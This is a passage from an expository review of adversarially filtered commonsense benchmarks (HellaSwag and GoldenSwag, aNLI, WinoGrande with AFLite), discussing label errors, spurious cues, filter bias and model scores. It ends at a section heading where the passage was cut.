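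*What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to all 10,042 validation questions, using the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label them. Claude looked for bad grammar and nonsense in one pass, and in another judged whether the official answer was the best and whether any other ending was equally good. It was given the official answer both times. The table gives the share of questions with each fault.

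| Fault | All | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical correct ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| At least one ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Official answer not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

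Claude found only 4.9% of the questions free of problems in the first pass. That figure is too low. A wrong ending is supposed to make no sense after the context, and Claude could see the context, so the 84.5% must include many endings that are wrong in the way the test intends. The 95.7% for ActivityNet contexts is also suspiciously high. Many of these contexts begin a sentence with a lower-case letter, which Claude may have counted as an error.

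The 21.1% of questions with another equally good ending are a more serious problem, because a model can lose marks for choosing that ending. When Chizhov and colleagues accepted those endings as correct, all ten models they tested scored higher.

They also argue that a question with no sensible ending can only be answered by guessing, but their own results count against this. On those questions Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, picked the official answer 70% of the time by the usual method and 83% when given all four options together, compared with 25% for guessing. Either the official answer was the least bad of the four or something about its style made it identifiable.

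The same doubt applies to the highest scores. Claude judged that 3.7% of the official answers are not the best. If so, a model that always chose the best ending would score about 96%. Cloudflare's model scored 99.1%, so either it agrees with the answer key on most of the questions where the key is wrong, or Claude misjudged most of those questions.

### Removing the context

Chizhov and colleagues then tested the ten models without the context. Eight had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and two had 32 billion. The researchers scored each text by its average log-probability per token:

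L = (1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here yₜ is the token at position t and n is the number of tokens. The model's answer is the option with the highest L. For the test without context, they removed everything except the opening words of the final sentence, such as "He", if the question had any.

On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Replacing the context with the filler text "Lorem ipsum" gave similar results, and the small models kept between 55% and 71% of their choices. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the context is not decisive in about 68% of cases.

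That goes too far, since a model can use the context and still pick the ending it would have picked without it. Comparing accuracy with and without the context is a better guide. Their published proportions add up to an accuracy of about 62% with the context and 47% without it for Llama 3.2 1B (a small model from Meta), and about 84% and 62% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Both models kept around 60% of their margin over guessing when they saw only the endings. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, depended more on the context when it could compare all four options, with accuracy falling from 86% to 50% without it.

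Memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation, though it is possible because WikiHow and the HellaSwag questions are both publicly available online. The models often gave the same wrong answer with and without the context, which memory of the right answers would not explain. *DataComp-LM* (2024) also removed text matching HellaSwag questions from its pretraining data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's HellaSwag score did not fall.

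Length is one of the cues. Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct ending was the longest of the four and 59% when a wrong ending was the longest.

### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues used their labels to cut HellaSwag down to a cleaner subset called GoldenSwag. They first removed six toxic questions and those with a nonsensical or ungrammatical context, which left 5,972 of the 10,042. Removing questions with a bad correct ending or ungrammatical wrong ones left 3,806. They then removed questions with a doubtful official answer, no sensible ending or several good ones, which left 3,111, and limits on differences in length reduced these to 2,601. Finally, they discarded every question that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. That left 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original set.

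Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while smaller models scored lower. Without the context, the smaller models scored below 25%. That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final step in building GoldenSwag was a form of adversarial filtering, and the researchers tested it on the same ten models they had used to filter.

The subset also tests different material, since all but 27 of its questions come from WikiHow and almost none from the video scenes that SWAG started from.

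### Where the faults come from

The ActivityNet contexts and correct endings are captions that people wrote, and filtering did not change them. GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so Chizhov and colleagues are mistaken in blaming it for the bad grammar in the contexts, such as "People is around the field."

GPT wrote the wrong endings, but the ActivityNet captions also influenced them. If errors fall independently on a question's three wrong endings, Claude's labels imply that about 17% of individual wrong endings on ActivityNet are ungrammatical, against 11.7% of correct ones. On WikiHow the figures are about 15% and 3.4%. The gap is much smaller on ActivityNet, probably because GPT had trained on the captions and learned to write like them. Some machine-written endings may also have been harder to spot among the sloppy captions than in WikiHow's edited prose.

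The equally good endings are the fault most easily traced to filtering, because sensible continuations also get past the filter. Questions with such endings are about twice as common on ActivityNet as on WikiHow, and ActivityNet is where human accuracy was only 60% after filtering. The workers removed many of these endings, but evidently not all. Measuring how much filtering increased their share would require labeling a sample of GPT's endings from before the filtering.

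The human repairs may have made some questions answerable without the context. The researchers kept the wrong endings that workers liked least, and a worker can dislike an ending because it doesn't fit the context or because it is absurd in any context. Absurd endings raise human accuracy just as well, but a model can rule them out without reading the context. Showing some workers the endings alone would have identified the absurd ones.

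## aNLI and filtering among human-written explanations

SWAG and HellaSwag took their correct answers from people and their wrong ones from a language model, so a model could score well by recognising machine-written text. In August 2019, three months after HellaSwag, *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test in which people wrote both the correct and the wrong answers. The filter chose which of these answers to present together.

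### Explaining what happened in between

Abductive reasoning is inference to the most plausible explanation. In the paper's example, Jenny cleans her house and goes to work, leaving a window slightly open. When she comes home, the house is a mess. A good explanation is that a thief broke in through the window, though the two sentences don't prove it.

In abductive natural language inference (aNLI, often written αNLI), each question gives an earlier and a later observation from a story, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. The test-taker picks the more plausible hypothesis, and guessing scores 50%. The dataset is ART, short for Abductive Reasoning in narrative Text.

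Formally, the right answer is the hypothesis h with the highest probability given both observations, O₁ and O₂. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) · P(h | O₁)

The first factor is how likely the second observation is, given the first observation and the hypothesis. The second factor is how likely the hypothesis is, given the first observation. A simpler model, which Bhagavatula and colleagues call the linear chain, replaces the first factor with P(O₂ | h), so it never uses the two observations jointly.

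The difference matters for a question about Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. One hypothesis is that the cashier was rude, and the other is that the store had only corn tortillas. A rude cashier is the more likely reason for a random shopper to leave frustrated, so the linear chain can choose the wrong hypothesis. Choosing the right one requires connecting Carl's frustration with what he came for.

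### Two pools of explanations

The observations are the beginnings and endings of stories in ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. For each pair, five crowd workers each wrote a plausible middle sentence of fewer than ten words. Three workers then edited each sentence to make the story implausible. They could add or remove at most four words (the main text of the paper says five), and had to keep the sentence grammatical and on topic, so a story about doctors could mention a diagnosis but not aliens.

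The training set has 17,801 pairs of observations, with an average of 4.05 plausible and 9.37 implausible hypotheses each. Each implausible hypothesis was made by editing a plausible one, so the two kinds should be similar in length, vocabulary and style. Both average just over eight words.

However, editing can also leave artifacts. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, reprint a question about a broken phone lanyard. The right answer says that it looked ripped or torn, and the wrong answer negates the same sentence with "didn't". If workers often negated a sentence to make it wrong, negation would be a spurious cue, as it was in SNLI.

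### Dual adversarial filtering

SWAG's filter kept the correct answer fixed and replaced only the distractors. The version for ART is "dual" because it can replace both. It uses BERT as the filter model and runs for 50 rounds:

1. Divide the questions at random into a training part and a held-out part, and train BERT on the training part.
2. For each held-out question, calculate δ, the model's score for the plausible hypothesis minus its score for the implausible one. If δ is positive, BERT has the question right.
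3. If δ is negative, keep the pair.
4. If BERT is right, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above the current "temperature" t, keep the pair anyway. Otherwise, replace it with another pair from the same story's two pools that has a lower δ.
5. Lower the temperature and start the next round.

The temperature is therefore the probability that the filter changes a question BERT answers correctly. In round i of n, counting from zero, it is

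t = 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + e^(0.3(i − 3n/4)))

With n = 50, t stays above 0.9 for about the first 30 rounds, passes 0.6 around round 38 and ends near 0.2. So early rounds change almost every question BERT gets right, and the last rounds change only about a fifth of them. This decline lets the dataset settle instead of changing wholesale each time a new model trains.

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models in abductive reasoning, reprints an example question. Brad gazes into a fountain downtown, then walks away whistling happily. The right answer is that he made a wish with a penny, and the wrong one is that he made a wish on a shooting star. In the table, the two sentences about a ring and all the scores are invented.

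| Plausible hypothesis (score) | Implausible hypothesis (score) | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Brad found a ring in the water (2.1) | Brad lost a ring in the water (0.4) | 1.7 |
| Brad found a ring in the water (2.1) | Brad made a wish on a shooting star (1.5) | 0.6 |
| Brad made a wish with a penny (1.2) | Brad lost a ring in the water (0.4) | 0.8 |
| Brad made a wish with a penny (1.2) | Brad made a wish on a shooting star (1.5) | −0.3 |

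Suppose the question starts the round with the first pair, which BERT gets right with a δ of 1.7. The random number, 0.35, is below the temperature, 0.9, so the filter has to change the pair. Any of the other three can replace it, since each has a lower δ. If the filter picks the last one, BERT wrongly scores the shooting star higher, and the pair stays until a later model gets it right.

In this example, δ fell partly because the wrong answer became more convincing to BERT and partly because the right answer became less so. SWAG's filter could not lower δ in the second way. Selecting right answers that are less convincing to BERT can remove those with giveaway cues, but it also favours weak explanations over good ones, and a weak right answer makes the question harder for people too.

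The filter also had few candidates to choose from. Average-sized pools give about 38 possible pairs per story, compared with about a thousand endings per context in SWAG.

Only the development set (1,532 questions) and the test set (3,059) went through this selection, which left one pair per story. The training set kept every hypothesis, so models learn from data with all its original cues and are then tested on data where selection with BERT has made some of those cues unreliable. This lowers the score of any model that relied on them.

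### The first results

Before filtering, BERT-Large scored more than 88%. After filtering, BERT scored 68.6% with both observations read together and 68.9% as a linear chain, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The majority vote of several crowd workers was right 91.4% of the time. There is no human score for the unfiltered questions, so we can't tell whether filtering also made the test harder for people.

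The scores of simple models are better evidence about spurious cues than the filter model's 20-point fall. A classifier that used sentence length, word overlap and sentiment scored 50.6%, and one that averaged word embeddings scored 50.5%. ESIM+ELMo, the strongest early system on SWAG, scored 58.8%, compared with 88.9% on ordinary inference questions. So at least the crude cues that revealed the answers in SNLI and Story Cloze are missing or very weak.

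BERT's learning curve flattened after about 10,000 training examples, so more data of the same kind would not have closed the gap. It did worst on questions with numbers, scoring 56.8% against 88.6% for people, though the sample had only 44 of these. It did best on questions about emotions (72.6%), where the wording of a hypothesis often gives a strong hint.

### Swapping the filter model

Bhagavatula and colleagues also built a version of the test with GPT as the filter model. This directly checked how much the choice of filter matters, because the stories and pools of hypotheses were the same.

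| Model | Before filtering | Filtered by GPT | Filtered by BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 52.6% | 63.1% |
| BERT, both observations together | over 88% | 72.0% | 68.6% |
| BERT, linear chain | – | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| ESIM+ELMo | – | 58.2% | 58.8% |

Each model scored lower on the version of the dataset for which it was the filter, GPT by 10.5 points and BERT by 3.4. BERT beat GPT on both versions, by 19.4 points on GPT's and 5.5 on its own. Both versions therefore rank the models correctly, but neither gives a reliable measure of the gap between them.

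Most of the drop, however, also occurred when a different model did the filtering. BERT lost about 16 points when GPT filtered the pairs, and GPT lost about 17 when BERT did. Many of the same pairs must have been easy for both models. Bhagavatula and colleagues took this as a reasonable sign, though no guarantee, that ART would stay hard for future models. The trial couldn't settle that, because both models were already in use when the team built the test.

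In the two BERT rows, reading the observations together beat the linear chain by 6.7 points on the GPT-filtered version but had no advantage on the BERT-filtered version. The BERT filter also read both observations together, so it replaced pairs that such a model could solve, including pairs like Carl's tortillas, where the test should reward joint reading. Zellers and colleagues had restricted SWAG's filter to style to avoid this problem.

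### What one hypothesis or one observation gives away

BERT scored 59.5% on the final test when it saw only the two hypotheses. This is 9.5 points above chance, about half its margin when it saw the full question. Some of those 9.5 points may be legitimate, because an edited sentence can be odd in any story, but the hypotheses clearly still contain cues to the answer.

The stronger filter, GPT, did not leave fewer artifacts in the hypotheses. The same hypothesis-only BERT scored 55.9% on the GPT-filtered version. This may be because the filter scored each hypothesis together with the observations. A pair of hypotheses that is hard for a model given the observations can still be easy for a model given only the hypotheses, and the procedure did not test for this.

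With the second observation added, BERT reached 66.6%, two points below its score on the full question. With only the first added, it reached 63.5%. Crowd workers who examined 1,000 test questions found that in 45.3% of them the wrong hypothesis was unlikely to lead to the second observation. In those questions, the second observation is enough to identify the right hypothesis. A model that answered all of them correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 73%, so a score of 66.6% does not require any spurious cue.

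In another 32.5% of the questions, the wrong hypothesis was unlikely to follow the first observation. In the remaining 22.2%, it made a coherent story that was less plausible than the right one. BERT did worst on this last group, at 62.5%.

Partial-input scores can understate the cues in a dataset or overstate how much a model relies on them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that a hypothesis-only model for SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6% when it also saw a single word of the premise. The 59.5% figure would likewise miss cues that span an observation and a hypothesis. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models trained on data full of cues still changed their answers when an edit to the context reversed the correct label. Those experiments used other inference datasets, but they are a reason not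 to read BERT's 59.5% as the share of ART it answered without reasoning about the story.

Training BERT on ART first also raised its score on DPR, a small set of pronoun questions, from 72.5% to 86.0%, and on the Winograd Schema Challenge from 70.0% to 74.0%. It made no useful difference on HellaSwag, which has plenty of training data of its own. The gains suggest that ART's stories and explanations are useful training data, but they aren't evidence for the filtering, because the training set was unfiltered.

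### A hundred new votes on each question

A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) carried out the most thorough audit of the questions. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, they collected 100 new judgements on each of the 1,532 development questions. Workers had to pass a test before starting, and they were checked throughout with questions that nearly everyone agrees on.

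The new majority disagreed with the answer key on 10.6% of the questions, or about 163. In one of these, Sadie is on a huge hike and luckily pushes herself to the peak. Of the 100 workers, 58 thought the better explanation was that she almost gave up midway, while 42 chose the official answer, that she wanted to reach the top. The vote was close on many other questions.

A separate group of workers then gave 100 judgements on each of 200 questions. Their majority answer matched the first group's on 97% of the questions, but matched ART's answer key on only 88.5%.

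Two features of the construction could explain this. First, the answer marked wrong is the sentence that a worker tried to make implausible, whatever a vote would favor, and sometimes the worker failed. Second, filtering made such failures more likely to reach the test, because a pair whose "implausible" sentence is the better one tends to have a negative δ. Bhagavatula and colleagues did not publish the test pairs that the filter discarded, and Srikanth and colleagues had to ask them for some. Collecting 100 votes on a sample of the discarded pairs would show how much of the 10.6% is due to the filter.

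The models Nie and colleagues tested answered about 90% of the questions correctly where people agreed most, and close to 50% where people were most divided. It was therefore unclear whether many of the questions that models still got wrong in 2020 could be solved. Someone who always chose the majority answer of the 100 workers would score 89.4% against the official key.

### Scores up to 2026

RoBERTa-Large reached 85.3% on the development set in the same study, 17 points above BERT-Large. As with HellaSwag, better pretraining of the same architecture overcame most of the difficulty that filtering had added.

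Scores then rose slowly. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models without fine-tuning and judged aNLI nearly saturated, because the largest did no better than a model a sixth of its size. They found no sign that having parts of the test in the pretraining data raised the scores of two models they trained themselves. *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025) and *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abduction, add results for later models. The newest results come from *AbductionBench*, by Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), which used a sample of 50 questions.

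| Date | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 68.6% |
| 2020 | RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 85.3% |
| 2024 | DeBERTa-v3, fine-tuned | 90.6% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 85.5% |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 86.2% |
| April 2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 (both) | 87.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-5.6-Luna, writing out its reasoning | 93.3% |
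| November 2026 | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.0% |
| – | People | 91.4% |

The rows mix development and test questions, and differences of a point or two mean little. The November scores are based on only 50 questions and have a margin of error of about seven points, so they don't establish that the newest models beat people. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are generations apart but have the same score, as one would expect if errors in the answer key were limiting both scores.

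The audit helps separate those errors from the models' own. Madaan and colleagues scored the largest Llama model against both sets of labels. It got 85.5% with the official labels and 86.1% with the new majority labels. Those figures imply that it was right about 90% of the time where the two sets agree, and matched each almost equally often where they disagree. Bad labels therefore account for only part of its mistakes.

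By the same calculation, RoBERTa, which had been trained on ART, matched the answer key rather than the crowd on about 58% of the disputed questions. With 163 questions, the difference from Llama could be chance, but it would also arise if RoBERTa had learned in training to recognise sentences that workers had edited.

DeBERTa's 90.6% raises the same suspicion because it is slightly more than a model would score by always agreeing with the majority, if the test set has as many disputed answers as the development set. Srikanth and colleagues had people reword the hypotheses of 250 questions, half of which the original filter had discarded, and checked that each of the 2,098 new versions kept its answer. DeBERTa scored 85.6% on the originals and 73.5% on the rewordings. In about a fifth of the pairs of rewordings of the same question, it got one right and the other wrong. The 12-point drop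 suggests that part of DeBERTa's score depended on the exact words ART's workers had chosen, although some rewordings may be harder to understand.

The test is still hard enough to be useful for evaluating small models. In the *CEDAR-GRPO* experiments, four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored between 65% and 74% on 400 ART questions, and between 72% and 80% after reinforcement learning on other abductive tasks.

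## WinoGrande and the AFLite algorithm

The filters behind SWAG, HellaSwag and aNLI all drew on a pool of spare answers. A Winograd-style question has none, because its two options are the two people or things in the sentence. For WinoGrande, released in 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore used AFLite to delete whole questions, and they collected enough questions to be able to discard most of them.

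### Writing questions in pairs

WinoGrande follows the Winograd Schema Challenge but puts a blank where the pronoun would be. In one question, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert. Changing one word, called the trigger word, from "less" to "more" produces the question's twin, whose answer is Samuel. Twins defend against spurious cues because a cue that doesn't involve the trigger word favours the same name in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them.

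Good twins are slow to write. Kocijan and colleagues recall that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original challenge, managed about three pairs an hour. Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.40 a pair. To keep workers from repeating themselves, the researchers had each one pick a word from a random WikiHow article and use it in both sentences. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs concern two people of the same gender with contrasting traits, and others concern two objects with contrasting properties.

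The workers wrote 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly better, and the answer couldn't be guessed from the words around the blank alone. About 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

### The algorithm

SWAG's procedure trains its filter model again in every round, which is expensive with a model the size of BERT. AFLite uses the large model only to produce embeddings, once, and leaves the repeated work to linear classifiers that train very quickly:

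1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the 53,000 questions (5,000 for training and 1,000 for validation), then discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa to compute an embedding for each of the other 47,000 questions. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random and train a logistic regression to predict from the embedding which option is correct. Have it answer all the questions that were not in its draw. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
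4. Give each question a predictability score, the share of these held-out predictions that are correct.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3 with the remaining questions. Stop after a round that deletes fewer than 500, or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

If E(q) is the set of held-out predictions for question q, and y is its correct answer, the score is

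score(q) = |{p ∈ E(q) : p = y}| / |E(q)|

In the first round, each of the 64 classifiers trains on 10,000 questions and answers the other 37,000, so each question gets about 50 held-out predictions (64 × 37,000/47,000). The table shows invented counts for three WinoGrande questions, two of which are twins about climbing.

| Question | Predictions | Correct | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
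| William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because ___ was weak | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | eligible for deletion |
| The same, with "strong" | 52 | 40 | 0.77 | eligible for deletion |
| Robert and Samuel, with "less" | 49 | 27 | 0.55 | stays |

The first two questions score above the threshold, but AFLite removes a question only if it is also among the 500 highest scorers. If 500 others score between 0.77 and 0.90, AFLite removes the "weak" question and keeps its twin for now. The next 64 classifiers then train without the removed questions. If many of the removed questions shared a cue with the twin, the twin's score may fall below 0.75, and it stays in the dataset.

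Cutting 47,000 questions to the final 12,282 takes about 70 rounds at 500 questions a round. The scores become much less reliable as the dataset shrinks. With 12,282 questions left, each classifier trains on 10,000 and answers only about 2,300, so a question gets about 12 held-out predictions. Blind guessing would reach a score of 0.75, or nine correct out of 12, about 7% of the time. With 50 predictions, the chance is well under one in a thousand.

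AFLite's classifiers were presumably doing worse than guessing by the last round. The loop stopped with more than 10,000 questions left, so under the stopping rule fewer than 500 can have scored above the threshold in that round. Independent guessing would have put around 700 of the last 12,000 questions above it, allowing for variation in the number of predictions. The classifiers also shared about four-fifths of their training data, so they tended to be right or wrong together, which makes extreme scores more common. AFLite had gone beyond removing patterns that carry over from one question to another and left a collection in which such patterns tend to mislead.

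### What the filter took out

Sakaguchi and colleagues divided the 12,282 questions that survived AFLite into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. They also released about 31,700 of the questions it removed as extra training data, for a total of 43,972. The usual training set combines both groups, so most of its 40,938 questions are ones the filter removed, while the validation and test sets contain only questions that survived.

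To see what filtering had done, they reduced each embedding to a single number, its position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most. They then compared the distribution p of this number for questions whose answer is option 1 with the distribution q for questions whose answer is option 2, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

This measure is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 after AFLite. Deleting questions at random barely changed it (2.51), and a filter based on single words lowered it only to 2.42. That filter measured how strongly each word is associated with option 1 as the answer, added these values up over each sentence, and kept only the twin pairs whose two sentences had similar totals.

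The comparison with the word-based filter supports the claim that the patterns are not in individual words. The fall to 0.12 is weaker evidence, because Sakaguchi and colleagues measured it on the same embeddings that AFLite used for filtering. The fall confirms that the algorithm worked as intended on RoBERTa's embeddings, but another model's embeddings might still separate the answers.

It is also unclear what counts as a spurious cue in the deleted questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues give the climbing pair as an example of bias because it pairs a bad trait with the worse performer and a good trait with the better one. A model can use that pattern without knowing anything about climbing, but it is also common sense that weak climbers stay on the beginner walls. AFLite can't distinguish the shortcut from the common sense. Fine-tuning adjusts embeddings until a linear function of them gives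 the right answer, so a linear classifier on those embeddings mostly recovers what RoBERTa learned from its 5,000 examples, whether that was a shortcut or common sense.

AFLite scores each question separately, so it often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the surviving questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because a separate study found that only 568 of the 1,267 validation questions still had their twin, so 55% did not.

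When AFLite removes only one twin from a pair, it tends to delete the one for which a cue works and keep the one for which the cue fails, so the opposite of the cue can become useful. Later rounds may remove some of these reversed cues, but only if they show up in the fixed embeddings. Random selection wouldn't have this effect. Under the original plan for the Winograd challenge, which was to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, a cue unrelated to the trigger word would still have been right only half the time.

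### The first results

The table gives accuracy on the filtered test set, where guessing scores 50%. The "nearby words" models were trained and tested only on the text from two words before the blank to the end of the sentence. DPR is the older collection of 1,886 pronoun questions that was also used to test transfer from aNLI.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web-search system built for the original challenge | 49.6% |
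| Ensemble of language models, no fine-tuning | 50.9% |
| BERT, nearby words only | 51.9% |
| RoBERTa, nearby words only | 50.0% |
| BERT, trained on DPR | 51.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on DPR | 58.9% |
| BERT, trained on WinoGrande | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| People (majority of three) | 94.0% |

The nearby-words scores are the best early evidence that WinoGrande is free of simple cues. AFLite may not be the only reason, because the human checkers had already rejected questions whose answers could be guessed from the words around the blank. Sakaguchi and colleagues published no such score for the unfiltered questions, so the effects of the checkers and the algorithm can't be separated.

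RoBERTa had the best score on WinoGrande even though it was the filter model, just as BERT-Large did on HellaSwag. When trained on DPR, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the original Winograd questions and 58.9% on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that WinoGrande is harder, but it shows only that WinoGrande is harder for RoBERTa, because AFLite used RoBERTa's embeddings to select the questions.

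Training on WinoGrande also improved scores on other benchmarks. RoBERTa reached 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, compared with 83.1% when trained on DPR. On COPA, a test about causes and effects, its score rose from 86.4% to 90.6% when it was trained on WinoGrande before COPA. Sakaguchi and colleagues suggested that WinoGrande may teach useful common sense, or that the older tests may contain the same cues as WinoGrande's training questions, most of which AFLite had rejected. They did not choose between the two explanations.

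### A result in a footnote

RoBERTa's 79.1% came from training on all 40,938 questions. A footnote reports that when BERT and RoBERTa trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions, both scored no better than chance. The size of the training set can't explain this, as RoBERTa's scores with random samples from the full training set make clear:

| Training questions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 160 | 50.4% |
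| 640 | 58.6% |
| 2,558 | 67.6% |
| 10,234 | 74.7% |
| 40,938 | 79.1% |
| 9,248, filtered only | about 50% |

So RoBERTa did better on the test after training on 640 unfiltered questions than on 9,248 filtered ones. One possible explanation is that AFLite deleted the clear, easy questions from which a model can learn what the blank is for and which facts bear on it, leaving only hard ones. If so, it removed useful training examples along with the cues, as Gururangan and colleagues had feared deletion would.

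A less comfortable reading is that a model trained on the deleted questions learns cues that still work in the test. AFLite removed questions whose answers linear classifiers could predict from one set of embeddings. A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa can learn patterns that those classifiers could not express, and if some of them remain in the test, they account for part of the 79.1%.

AFLite's method makes the result less surprising on either reading. The algorithm deletes questions until training on one part of the collection no longer helps to predict the answers in the rest, and the filtered training and test sets are two parts of that collection. A chance score is therefore close to what AFLite is designed to produce, and to Zellers and colleagues' definition of an adversarial dataset.

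Later experiments point to a third explanation, that training failed. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) tracked RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer to each WinoGrande question during training. They called questions "ambiguous" if the confidence fluctuated a lot and "easy-to-learn" if it was steadily high. Then they trained new models on selected parts of the unfiltered training set.

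Models trained on the most ambiguous 25% of the questions did well, but those trained on the most ambiguous 17% or less stayed at chance, even after several restarts. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the questions in that 17%, about 700, with easy ones, the model learned and beat a model trained on a random sample of the same size. The 9,248 filtered questions are 23% of the training set, between the 25% that worked and the 17% that failed.

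Swayamdipta and colleagues also used their own version of AFLite to choose a third of the training set, about 13,600 questions. RoBERTa trained on these scored 76.8% on the validation set, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set. On the original Winograd questions, it scored 86.6%, compared with 85.6% for the random third and 86.0% for the full set. A model can therefore learn the task quite well from questions that survive AFLite when there are enough of them, or when the filter stops earlier and leaves some easier ones in.

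This favours a mild form of the first reading, in which the easy questions mainly get training started. It doesn't rule out cues that survived filtering, since a model could also learn a simple pattern from 700 easy questions. RoBERTa scored 58.9% after training on DPR, which is a rough lower limit on what it can do without any WinoGrande training data. It scored 67.6% after training on 2,558 WinoGrande questions, but the extra nine points could come from better training material, familiarity with the format or cues specific to WinoGrande. Adding a few hundred easy questions from another source to the 9,248 filtered ones would help to separate these explanations.

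### Scoring twins together

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested for surviving cues by giving a model a point only if it answered both twins in a pair correctly, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50% to 25%. They retrained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on the 284 complete pairs in the validation set. The model answered 71.5% of the individual questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 58.5% of the pairs.

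Those two numbers imply that RoBERTa got both twins right in 166 pairs, one in 74 and neither in 44. Twins have opposite answers, so RoBERTa must have chosen the same name both times when it got exactly one right. This means that changing the trigger word did not change its answer in about a quarter of the pairs. Its answer did change in the other 210 pairs, and it got both twins right in 79% of those. That is hard to explain if the model relied mostly on cues unrelated to the trigger word.

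The same RoBERTa model scored 78.3% on the whole validation set, which implies about 84% on questions without a twin. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the unpaired questions may contain artifacts. Training on the missing twins can't explain the higher score, because the training set consists only of complete pairs. But the gap could also arise without artifacts. If AFLite deleted one twin, RoBERTa could easily answer at least one question in the pair, so its pretraining probably covered the subject. Where both twins survived, its pretraining may have covered little of the subject.

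Elazar and colleagues also ran two partial-input tests on the trained model. In one, they deleted both candidates, leaving text like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other, they kept only the clause with the pronoun.

| Test and input | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd, full | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original Winograd, no candidates | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Original Winograd, pronoun clause only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
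| WinoGrande, full | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, no candidates | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, pronoun clause only | 53.1% | 22.3% |

WinoGrande comes out much cleaner than the test that experts wrote by hand, and Elazar and colleagues credit AFLite for this. With 568 questions, the 53.1% score is within the margin of error of chance, though the 31.1% on pairs suggests that a little signal remains. However, the tests can't detect patterns that depend on both parts of a sentence, such as the one in the climbing questions, which links a trait in the second clause to a person in the first. The model also never trained on the shortened sentences, so its scores may understate what another model could learn from them.

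Elazar and colleagues' last experiment skipped fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer, hid the trigger word and had the model choose between the two possible trigger words, such as "large" and "small". Six models scored between 53% and 59% on single WinoGrande questions and between 8% and 21% on pairs, where guessing would score 25%. A model scores below 25% when it tends to choose the same word for both sentences in a pair. They concluded that pretraining had given these models almost no common sense of the kind WinoGrande requires, and that most of fine-tuned models' commonsense ability comes from the training questions.

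That conclusion is too strong. AFLite kept the validation questions because RoBERTa's embeddings did not reveal the answer, so poor results from RoBERTa and its relatives are partly a product of selection. On the original Winograd questions, ALBERT, another relative of BERT, scored 58% on pairs in the same experiment. ALBERT's learning curve on WinoGrande also weakens the conclusion. In a new division of the data, its score on pairs rose from 17% with no training to 53% after 2,000 questions, then only to 64% after 16,000. Two thousand questions can't cover much of everyday life. If training mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had, one would expect a quick rise followed by a slow one. Elazar and colleagues mention this explanation themselves.

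### Rewording the questions

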